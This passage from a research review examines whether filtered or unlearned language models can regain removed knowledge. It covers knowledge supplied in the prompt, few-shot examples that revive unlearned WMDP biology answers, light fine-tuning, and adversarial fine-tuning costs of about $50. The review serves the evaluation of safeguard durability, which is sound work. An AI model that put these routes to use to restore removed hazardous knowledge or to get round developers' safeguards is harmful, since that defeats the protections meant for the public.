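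Contradictory facts also produced lower scores in RippleEdits. In case B, GPT-3 scored 91.3% with recent facts and 65.6% with false facts about well-known subjects, for which it has probably learned the true facts most firmly. Some of that difference may arise because the recent facts involve better-known objects, which would make them easier to work with even without a conflict.

When a model fails a test with the new fact in its prompt, it may give no real answer rather than its old one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures by LLaMA, taken from all their types of test. In 71%, the model gave no real answer and wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". It gave its old answer in only 11%.

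A model can also rely too heavily on the prompt. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a counterfactual premise. The models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned, and never became good at ignoring an irrelevant premise. Yamin and colleagues think commercial models tend to favor the facts in their weights because developers train them to be factual. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into pretraining instead, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question, so a transformer can learn when the prompt should override its weights.

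A filtered model mostly avoids the conflict because it has no competing belief about the missing step. It has not learned that the Tarrow's strike wheel should turn forwards, or by five teeth. When the owner supplies the correct instruction, the model is in much the same position as GPT-3 when given a recent fact. In this one respect, deleting the step makes the model easier to correct than teaching it a false version would.

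The model may still have expectations that conflict with the prompt. If general clock manuals warn against turning any wheel backwards, a model trained on them may question the owner's instruction or reverse it without saying so, just as GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have treated it as implausible that rain could make Timmy eat vegetables. This problem should not arise with the number of teeth, because no general rule about clocks specifies it.

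## Filtered models that are handed the missing text

A filtered model given the missing text in its prompt has no earlier belief to set aside, so one would expect it to use the text readily. Shumailov and colleagues build on this to argue that if a prompt can put removed knowledge back, removal alone cannot control what the model does for its users. They call this process "ununlearning", and their definition covers knowledge the model never learned as well as knowledge a developer removed.

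### Why removal leaves a way back

The argument starts with a model M that takes inputs from a set X. This set includes the training data and everything that users later put in the prompt. The developer marks part of it, X̂, as forbidden and applies a removal method u, which gives a new model M̂:

u(M, X̂) = M̂

As in the tiger example, ununlearning succeeds if:

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

The definition doesn't depend on how u works, so it applies even to filtering, which changes only the training data. A user can still put the removed material in the prompt, and the model can use it through in-context learning, the ability to do a task from a description or examples in the prompt without having trained on that task. Shumailov and colleagues concede that a description isn't enough for every task.

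The model also needs the surrounding knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which follow from them. In their animal example, "striped" is an axiom, and the cat and the tiger are theorems. If the developer deletes both the cat and the tiger, the user only has to add a second sentence of explanation.

Harmless facts can also lead to the forbidden result without anyone stating it. Suppose one collector's note lists 36 teeth on the Tarrow's strike wheel, and another places the notch that releases the locking pin a twelfth of a turn behind it. Neither note explains how to free the pin, so a filter that looks for step 2 would let both through. But a twelfth of 36 is three, so a model that knows what a release notch does can work out that the wheel has to go back three teeth. Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers can't easily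 predict which conclusions a set of harmless facts will allow. They also ask, without answering, who is responsible when a user supplies a harmless axiom and the model derives a harmful theorem from it.

The formula's weakness is that it sets no limit on what the prompt may contain. The claim is nearly trivial if the prompt may contain the whole answer, because a model that can copy will satisfy it. Allowing only one step in the prompt makes the claim much stronger, because the model must then combine that step with what it already knows. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how far the stronger claim holds.

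### A thousand questions with the abstract attached

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with the relevant text in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of proxy papers behind their filter and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted every question to meet three conditions:

1. It has a single correct answer, which experts would know without the abstract.
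2. Non-experts would find it hard without the abstract.
3. Non-experts would find it trivial with the abstract.

They also tried to prevent the guessing that had inflated scores on WMDP-Bio. They told Claude in advance which letter the correct answer should have, and asked it to write options of similar length and avoid making the correct one the longest. They also told it not to mention the paper in the question, so that the question would make sense in the closed-book version too.

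Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues plot the closed-book and open-book scores in a bar chart without printed percentages, so the size of any remaining gap is hard to judge. Even a small gap might show how much background knowledge helps a model understand what it reads. But adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts.

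Another result supports the view that filtering leaves reading ability intact. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The unfiltered and strongly filtered models both scored 47%, and the weakly filtered model scored 54%. A second table puts the unfiltered model at 52%, so the weakly filtered model's lead may not mean much, but there is no sign that filtering hurt performance.

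The open-book test can't show whether a filtered model can combine a supplied step with facts it learned in training. The third condition requires the abstract to contain the whole answer, so the test measures reading comprehension. A model may only need to find which of the four options matches the wording of a sentence in the abstract.

The instructions to Claude asked for questions that require "a deep understanding" and "solid background knowledge", which conflicts with the aim of making them trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so Claude may have written some questions that need biology knowledge beyond what the abstract supplies. O'Brien and colleagues don't report results for such questions separately or describe trying the questions on human non-experts.

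### Reading an answer and composing one

The model is reading if the correct answer follows from the supplied text alone. It is composing if the answer follows from the supplied text and the model's stored knowledge together, but from neither by itself.

Suppose the prompt says that turning the Tarrow's strike wheel back three teeth frees the locking pin. To answer "How far do I turn the wheel?", the model only has to read the prompt. To answer "The pin is free, so how do I fit a new one?", it needs only stored knowledge. "How do I replace the locking pin, starting with the back plate on?" requires composition, because the model has to put the supplied step in the right place among the steps it knows.

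In their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues never gave a filtered model one missing step and asked it to work out the rest. The closest evidence comes from Cohen and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-3 that combined true recent facts in the prompt with facts it had learned in training almost without error. But nobody had filtered related knowledge out of GPT-3's training data. A filtered model may lack some of the facts it needs to combine with the new one.

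### An experiment with one missing link

Researchers could safely run the missing experiment with 200 invented clocks, each with a four-step repair and one arbitrary step like the Tarrow's. They would describe every step in many short documents with varied wording, then train one copy of a model on all the documents and another copy only on those that don't mention the arbitrary step.

Instead of pretraining a model from scratch, the researchers could start from the copy of the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues saved just before annealing and have since published. Its training data can't mention clocks that nobody had invented yet. The full training run took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Annealing uses an eleventh of the tokens, so each of the two copies would need about half a day on the same equipment.

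Both copies would then answer open-ended questions that require the arbitrary step and at least one other step. The filtered copy would get each question with four different prompts:

| Added to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how often the model can guess the missing step |
| The missing step for this clock | Tests whether the model can join it to stored steps |
| The missing step for another clock | Shows whether any text about clocks raises the score |
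| The whole repair | Shows how well the model does by reading alone |

Separate questions would check that the model can recall the other steps and repeat the supplied one. Otherwise a model that had forgotten how to fit a pin would appear to be bad at composing. The main result would be the share of the lost performance that one link restores:

share restored = (L − F) / (U − F)

F is the filtered model's score with nothing added, L is its score with the missing link, and U is the unfiltered model's score with nothing added. If these were 5%, 65% and 80%, the link would restore 60 of the 75 lost points, or 80%. With 200 clocks, a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to tell a large effect from a small one.

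The researchers could repeat the experiment with wider filters that also remove some of the documents about fitting pins or opening cases. If the restored share stayed high, removing more related text would add little protection. A rapid fall would mean that the models relied heavily on this harmless-looking background to use the text they were handed. The researchers should also run every condition with and without written reasoning, since small models often fail to combine facts when they answer immediately.

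### Unfamiliar words and long instructions

The abstracts in the open-book test came from the kind of literature that the filter removes, so they contained many words that were rare in the filtered models' training data. The models still did well, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary does little harm when a model only has to find a statement. But the words weren't entirely new, because documents with only one term from the filter's word list stayed in the training data. The list also includes fairly ordinary scientific terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". And a model can match an unfamiliar word in the question to the same word in the abstract even if it hasn't learned what the word means.

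A model that has to explain what to do must understand the supplied text, not just match it. Suppose the supplied instruction is to turn the arbor until the warning piece lifts. A model that never learned that an arbor is a shaft can repeat the instruction but can't tell the owner which part to hold. Rathi and Radford's medicine-filtered models failed similarly when they repeated medical terms from a question and then misused them.

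The user can add definitions to the prompt, but the model then has to apply them. If it applies each one correctly 95% of the time and the instructions contain ten unknown terms, it will get all ten right in only about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰), assuming independent errors.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is enough for an abstract but not for a repair manual. Their questions also didn't require the models to combine several documents. Detkov and colleagues found that larger, unfiltered models could follow short chains of facts through a prompt with sixteen decoys, so having several pieces of information in a prompt isn't a barrier in itself. It is unclear whether a filtered model would do as well.

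Missing background probably matters most when the supplied text was written for experts. A clockmakers' manual may leave out how to let down the mainspring before opening the case, because every clockmaker knows how. An unfiltered model can fill in the omission from other manuals, but a model trained with those manuals filtered out will follow the page and skip the step.

### Searching for something the model doesn't know

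The open-book test always supplied the right abstract. In ordinary retrieval, the user or the model has to write a query that finds the right page. The Tarrow's owner can search for the clock by name. But if the clock's maker bought the striking mechanism from another company, the only useful page might be about the "Orrin type 4" and not mention the Tarrow. The query would then need a name that neither the owner nor the filtered model knows, although an unfiltered model might recall it.

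A model with a search tool can sometimes solve this as a two-hop question, with one search for each hop. The first search finds a collector's page that says the Tarrow contains an Orrin type 4, and the second finds the instructions for that mechanism. This works only if some page connects the everyday name to the specialist one and the model then looks up that unfamiliar name.

The model also has to detect that it is missing information. A filtered model may have learned enough about other clocks to guess confidently instead of searching. If it searches and finds one page that gives three teeth and another that gives five, it has no stored knowledge to help it choose. It can still compare the sources or look for a third, but the open-book test doesn't measure how well it does this.

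O'Brien and colleagues therefore say only that retrieval may weaken filtering when the harmful information is easy to find by searching, in which case the user might not need the model at all. They couldn't have tested a real search with their own models, because they didn't train them to be fluent chatbots or agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks).

A developer can also use a filtered model's dependence on supplied text to control access to sensitive information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a closed model could connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. A vetted biologist would then get a model that can consult the field's literature, while other users would get the filtered model alone. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any database they can obtain.

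### Related text can revive an unlearned model

The text supplied to a filtered model has to contain the missing information or enough facts to infer it. An unlearned model may still have the information in its weights, so text without the answer could be enough to elicit it. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) looked for this effect in versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, produced with five unlearning methods.

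Each biology question from WMDP came after a series of other questions with their answers. These examples were from WMDP itself, a set of safe expert questions on neighbouring topics, or the high-school and college biology parts of MMLU. The table shows the results for Zephyr 7B without unlearning and after three of the unlearning methods. ELM trains a model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the topic, RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the topic, and SimNPO trains it to make unwanted answers less likely.

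| Zephyr 7B (% correct on WMDP biology) | No examples | WMDP examples | Safe expert examples | School and college examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| ELM | 27 | 40 | 47 | 56 |
| RMU | 32 | 25 | 24 | 29 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

After ELM, the school and college examples restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. They were the least specialised of the three kinds, so they are unlikely to have given the answers away, and much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The examples may work because a run of correct biology answers leads the model to write like an expert again, which undoes what ELM taught it. But the same examples raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Llama 3 8B only from 33% to 39%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

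Examples pushed the other methods' scores down to about the level of guessing, but this doesn't show that those methods were more successful, because a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The SimNPO version of Zephyr answered 67% of the safe expert questions correctly without examples and exactly 25% with them, even when the examples came from the same safe set. Text in a prompt can't delete anything from the weights, so the examples must have disrupted the way the model answers. Several other unlearned models also scored exactly 25% on these questions, which would happen if they chose the same letter every time and the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

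Diamant and colleagues say the WMDP examples simulate someone who already knows part of a hazardous field and wants the model to extend that knowledge. But they chose the examples by topic, not to supply a fact that the next question needed. Their experiment therefore tests whether context brings back stored knowledge, not whether a model can use a missing fact once it is supplied.

The same method could help an evaluator who doesn't know how a developer removed a topic. If related text without the answers raises the score sharply, the model probably still has the knowledge. If only text with the missing information helps, the result is consistent with filtering. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored below the unfiltered one when given sixteen sample questions, but did well when the abstract contained the answer.

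## Teaching a model one missing fact by light fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can often repeat a new fact without being able to use it. After a little fine-tuning, a model might complete "To free the Tarrow's locking pin, turn the strike wheel back by" with "three teeth" every time. But to help the owner, it also has to fit that step in among the steps it has already learned.

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, measured this difference in small models of the time. They fine-tuned each model on a one-sentence definition of something new to it, then tested it on sentences that the definition should make easier to complete. A model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror serial should prefer "scared" to "athletic" as the ending of "Dracula makes me feel". On simple cases like this, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, an early open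 model, from 34% to 58%. Putting the definition in the prompt instead raised it to 60%.

The gap was much wider on real sentences from Wikipedia, which call for more inference. There, Onoe and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the missing words better. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity only from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped much more when the missing words appeared in the definition itself, so the model had mostly learned to repeat those words. Fine-tuning also reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy on similar questions about other things from 34% to 18%.

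### Facts that work in only one direction

A fine-tuned model can sometimes recall a fact only in the order in which the training sentences stated it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. When the training sentences put the name first, the model could not supply the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Training on many rewordings of each fact made no difference.

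The failure lies in how models learn from training text, since a model can easily reverse a sentence in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues also found signs of it in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developer may have trained it to withhold personal information.

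A model fine-tuned on the missing fact can also fail when a question reverses the order used in training. Suppose every training sentence goes from the wheel to the pin, as in "turning the strike wheel back three teeth frees the locking pin". An owner with a stuck pin would ask what frees it, so the question starts with the pin. Training text that states the fact in both directions avoids the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report large gains on reversed questions when models train on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact.

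Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a partial exception. They built an invented world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. A model fine-tuned on many connected facts about this world did somewhat better than chance on reversed ones. They suggest that other facts can give the model a second way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" partly through "eagles have wings". A step in clock repair also has many related facts, but a model taught only that step would have to rely on the related facts it had learned from the filtered data.

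### Two new facts, learned separately

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models can join facts they learned by fine-tuning. They wrote 693 invented chains, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and always put the two facts in separate training documents. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, to give them practice at joining facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 chains, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

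Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. In Llama and Qwen, where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the correct city was about as improbable as a city taken from another question, so these models were not narrowly missing the right answer.

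Storage order may contribute to the failure, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. If a model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, then by the time it works out "Hay", it has already passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. But some facts would be in the right order by luck, so if this were the only obstacle, the models should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed. They also tried adding a training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity internally, but the model learned to do this only for the questions it trained on.

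Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a similar gap with real facts from biomedical and academic databases. After fine-tuning, six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the new facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. Larger models did slightly better on the biomedical questions, but the gap remained wide.

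Llama did better when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document. It could then answer some two-hop questions immediately, even with a sentence or two about Russ's height and hobbies between the facts. Adding facts about three other couples lowered its accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance. Llama may not have been joining the facts at all, because a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" in the same document can learn to associate them directly and skip Hay. Similarly, a document that describes the whole Tarrow repair gives the model more than the missing link.

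Llama could also answer some of the questions without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten unrelated chains.

### One new fact and one old one

Restoring a missing link usually means teaching the model only one new fact, because it already knows the next one. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts connecting fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, then asked for facts about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had to know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

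The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. When it answered immediately, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, though accuracy varied widely by question type. No document could have mentioned both Nadia and Odersky, so the model must have joined the two facts internally.

This is the closest published analogue to a restored link. A filtered model fine-tuned on the Tarrow's missing step would also have one new fact from fine-tuning and related facts from pretraining, with no document containing both. However, Llama was trained on unfiltered data, so its knowledge of programming languages was intact. The new facts were also about people's tastes and workplaces, which are simpler than a step in a procedure.

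If recall were the only difficulty, the model would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65). It answered only 20% correctly, so the factor for joining the facts was about 0.3. The factor was about 0.6 in Liu and colleagues' data, where Llama 3 8B had learned both facts in pretraining. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but joining facts seems harder when one of them comes from fine-tuning.

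The new fact's place in the chain also matters. Balesni and colleagues always put it first. Shi compared both positions, using fine-tuning to replace facts the models already believed. When the new fact was the last link, so the answer was the word the model had learned to say, three small models were right 81% to 89% of the time. When it came earlier, they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with their original facts. The Tarrow's missing step has stored steps on both sides, so a fine-tuned model would need to reach it and then continue from it.

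### Learned as an answer

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the problem comes from how the model learns the bridge entity. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace it needs "Hay" as an input. In a two-hop question, it has to use the same internal representation for both purposes, and a representation good for producing the word may be bad for looking up a fact about Hay. The hypothesis fits the small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained, whose upper layers had learned to pass on an answer but not to look one up.

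Shi's experiments support this in larger models. On questions where the new fact came first, fine-tuned models gave the bridge entity as the answer in 25% to 56% of their errors, for example naming a country when asked for its head of state. Shi also examined Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the words that stand for the bridge, such as "her country". After fine-tuning, that state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions at the layer Shi compared. Replacing it with the representation the original model forms when reading the new country's name raised accuracy from under 30% to about 55%. The model could therefore take the second step once the bridge was in a usable form.

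Shi then developed a fine-tuning method that stores the new fact in this usable form, and repeated the experiment with fictional people and real things.

| Answering immediately (% correct) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Second fact alone, with the real thing named | 67 | 66 |
| Two-hop question, ordinary fine-tuning | 17 | 11 |
| Two-hop question, Shi's fine-tuning | 49 | 41 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gives results close to the 20% that Balesni and colleagues reported. But that figure depends on the training method, so an evaluator shouldn't count on it as a lasting limit. Shi reported the improvement in a single-author preprint that tested models with at most 14 billion parameters.

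Dai and colleagues also conclude that the fact is in the model but in the wrong place. When they copied the representation of the entity named in the question from one layer to another, which added no information, accuracy on chained questions rose two- to sixfold. However, they picked the most effective layers by checking which produced correct answers, so this result shows the best the model could do. They report that their training method based on this finding nearly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5. In Shi's tests, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so there is more evidence that the fact is in the wrong place than that any particular method fixes the problem.

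None of this fully explains why one old fact helps so much, a question Balesni and colleagues leave open. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) suggests an answer. Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled up to 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. For some of the people, the researchers then added statements that skip the bridge, such as the birthday of someone's friend without the friend's name. Accuracy on new two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for those people but stayed at 1% or 2% for people who never appeared in such statements.

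Ordinary text contains many statements of this kind about well-known things. A model has probably been trained on many sentences about "the language behind" some program and its creator, so it has had practice at getting from a description of Scala to Odersky, but no such practice with Hay. Karmim and colleagues didn't test natural text, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, a missing link that leads to a widely discussed part or method should be easier to restore by fine-tuning than one that leads to something obscure. A filter that deletes discussion of the neighbouring steps would then weaken the model's ability to build on them, even if the model could still state them.

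A test of recall could miss that loss. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. Before fine-tuning, a simple linear probe could read some facts from the model's internal state more easily than others, and this ease predicted new inferences better than recall did.

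### When the model can write out its reasoning

Almost all these low scores come from models that had to answer immediately. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, models that had performed at chance answered most of the questions correctly once they could write "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". Writing "Hay" turns the output into an input, a conversion the model couldn't make internally.

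Written reasoning should raise accuracy for the fictional people and real things from 20% to about 64%, where the main limit would be the model's knowledge of programming languages. This figure is estimated from the two recall rates and has not been measured.

The relevant test of a restored link allows written reasoning, because users have no reason to forbid it. Researchers forbid it to see what a model can do internally. Balesni and colleagues excluded reasoning models from a survey of 19 leading models because they couldn't always stop these models from reasoning. Many of the models they tested scored zero on most types of real-world two-hop question when answering immediately, even though they could recall both facts.

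Fine-tuning can also make written reasoning worse. When Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the facts without worked examples of step-by-step answers, it recalled the facts as well as before but was much worse at combining them in writing. Dai and colleagues likewise report that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped their fine-tuned models much less than moving the representations did. Training on hundreds of short answers may make a model worse at giving long ones. It isn't clear whether fine-tuning harms current reasoning models as much, since they have been trained far more on writing out their steps.

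### The prompt or the weights

Lampinen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fine-tuning and prompting. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information each way, then compared the probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers. On the celebrity data from *The Reversal Curse*, the model was almost perfect on reversed questions with the facts in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Prompting also worked much better on syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Its advantage was smaller in the invented world of 110 categories. Neither method worked well when the model was given only a thing's category and had to infer its other properties.

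In a preliminary experiment closer to supplying a missing step, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming expressions, loosely modelled on calculus, and tested the model on unseen combinations of the rules. Putting examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially when there were only a few.

The researchers had a language model read the training text in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this expanded data worked as well as putting the text in the prompt, and in many cases better. But this helps little when a user has only one missing fact to supply, because a model that can work out the consequences in its prompt has already given the user the answer. Training on those consequences only saves the user from asking again.

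The tests used one family of models and, in the main experiments, nonsense words, which can make the prompt route look worse than it would with realistic names. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. The prompt route also has limits. On the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*, the 8-billion-parameter transformers did best, getting about half the answers right, compared with a third for guessing, but they lost most of that lead when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

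For a single fact, prompting is usually better than fine-tuning. It takes no training, works in both directions, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the person who has the fact is not the person who will ask the questions. Someone could fine-tune an open-weight model on the Tarrow's missing step and publish the new version, so other owners could get the step without finding the manual. To fine-tune a hosted model, the same person would have to send the training examples to the host, which could inspect them before training.

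## What it costs to restore a whole filtered field

One sentence can hold a missing fact, but a filter usually removes thousands of documents. To restore all that knowledge, someone with an open-weight model has to fine-tune it on a lot of text from the missing field. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning, and they call a model tamper-resistant if it takes a lot of this fine-tuning to undo the model's safeguard.

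Published figures for restoring a filtered field to a language model range from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to more than 300 million. The models differ in size and training, but much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted as restored.

### Steps, tokens, computation and money

The simplest unit is the step, which is one adjustment of the model's weights. Steps are hard to compare across studies because each researcher decides how much text a step covers. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, about 8% as many as pretraining took. But each pretraining step covered far more text, so the fine-tuning used only 0.055% as many tokens.

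Counting tokens solves that problem but ignores the size of the model. A common estimate of the computation needed for training includes both:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Training a model ten times larger on the same text therefore takes about ten times the computation. Dividing C by a processor's speed and multiplying by its rental price gives the cost of the computation. That cost excludes the work of finding suitable text and learning how to train a model.

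Researchers also have to decide when to stop counting. Most use an unfiltered model of the same size as the finishing line, and call the filtered model restored when it does equally well. They judge this either by answers to test questions or by text loss, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction. Text loss is convenient because it changes smoothly even in small models, whose test scores may stay near chance regardless of what they have learned.

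However, a model can match another's text loss without matching its knowledge. Suppose that in a 100-token passage about the Tarrow clock, two tokens state details specific to that clock and the other 98 could appear in any article on clock repair.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each of the 2 factual tokens | 90% | 10% |
| Probability given to each of the other 98 | 30% | 32% |
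| Text loss | 1.18 | 1.16 |

The fine-tuned model has the lower loss because it predicts the ordinary words slightly better, but it still can't predict how far to turn the wheel.

### A novel's worth of medical text

The lowest figure comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, as Rathi and Radford had done. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research text until its loss on other medical research text matched the unfiltered model's.

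The largest document-filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), or 0.0005% as many as it saw in pretraining. It probably learned how medical papers are written, including their stock phrases, common terms and ways of reporting results. It is unlikely to have recovered the medical knowledge of a fifth of its training data from so little text.

The comparison also favours the filtered model. Both models were trained on educational web pages, but only the filtered one was then fine-tuned on research text. A stricter test would fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same text and check whether the filtered model ever matched its performance.

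Glarou and Jaggi added suppression to the filtering to make restoration harder. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made some of the removed medical text less likely. Matching the unfiltered model's text loss then took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. They acknowledge that this is still a small amount, at 0.010% of pretraining.

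They also measured the probability the models gave correct answers on medical questions. For the two largest sizes, they continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, well past the point where text loss had matched. The suppressed models still did worse on the questions than document-filtered models given the same fine-tuning. All of these models had passed the point of matching text loss, so reaching it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of medical knowledge.

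### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal describes how far behind the filtered model starts. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning would close the gap, so it doesn't conflict with much lower estimates of the compute needed for restoration.

Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, again by loss on medical text, and compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took 3 times as many. Token removal was the most durable, taking 13 times as many tokens as RMU to undo.

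Glarou and Jaggi found that, at 1.03 billion parameters, RMU took about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. This seems to reverse part of the ranking, but they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, whereas Rathi and Radford treated unlearning and filtering as alternatives. The two results are compatible if unlearning is weaker than filtering on its own but adds a little when a developer uses both.

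It is harder to explain why the results for token removal differ. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that undoing token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of about two. Model size could explain some of the difference, because Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was smaller and the ratio grew with size in their experiments, but they also used different filters. Neither ratio is safe to apply to another model.

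A model's performance before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it will need to recover the missing knowledge. The RMU model began with three times the token-removal model's loss on medical text, but most of that gap closed in the first few steps. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same pattern in a faulty version of their method, in which suppression and ordinary training shared a running record of recent weight changes. The faulty version raised medical loss by 10.99, while the version with separate records raised it by 0.47. Yet both took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone.

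### Where the 305 million tokens come from

O'Brien and colleagues judged their models by their answers to test questions and fine-tuned them on a far larger scale, training twice on a collection of proxy papers for a total of 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning up to that point, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

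O'Brien and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at 305 million tokens, and they don't identify that as a point of recovery. They present the scores after fine-tuning as curves and give no number of tokens at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Their claim that the models "resist" this much fine-tuning suggests that some of the gap remained. In a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write that it takes up to 305 million tokens to "recover the lost performance" of the filtered models, but the figure is better read as the amount of fine-tuning tested than as the amount needed for recovery.

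Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run took about 10 hours on a single GPU and would cost about $50. That fits the original training figures, because 0.055% of the 15,600 GPU hours used for pretraining is about nine hours. The estimate is sound for the price of one run, but it doesn't show that spending $50 reverses the safeguard.

Test scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the last stage of training, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing. In another experiment, they altered the models' internal activity directly, which raised multiple-choice scores but had little success on the cloze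 test. They suspect this made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models also had little knowledge to recover, because they started only about nine points behind the unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice questions. Matching a stronger unfiltered model would mean recovering more knowledge, and might take much more text.

### Protein models for less than $80

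Protein language models process chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models process words. They learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins.

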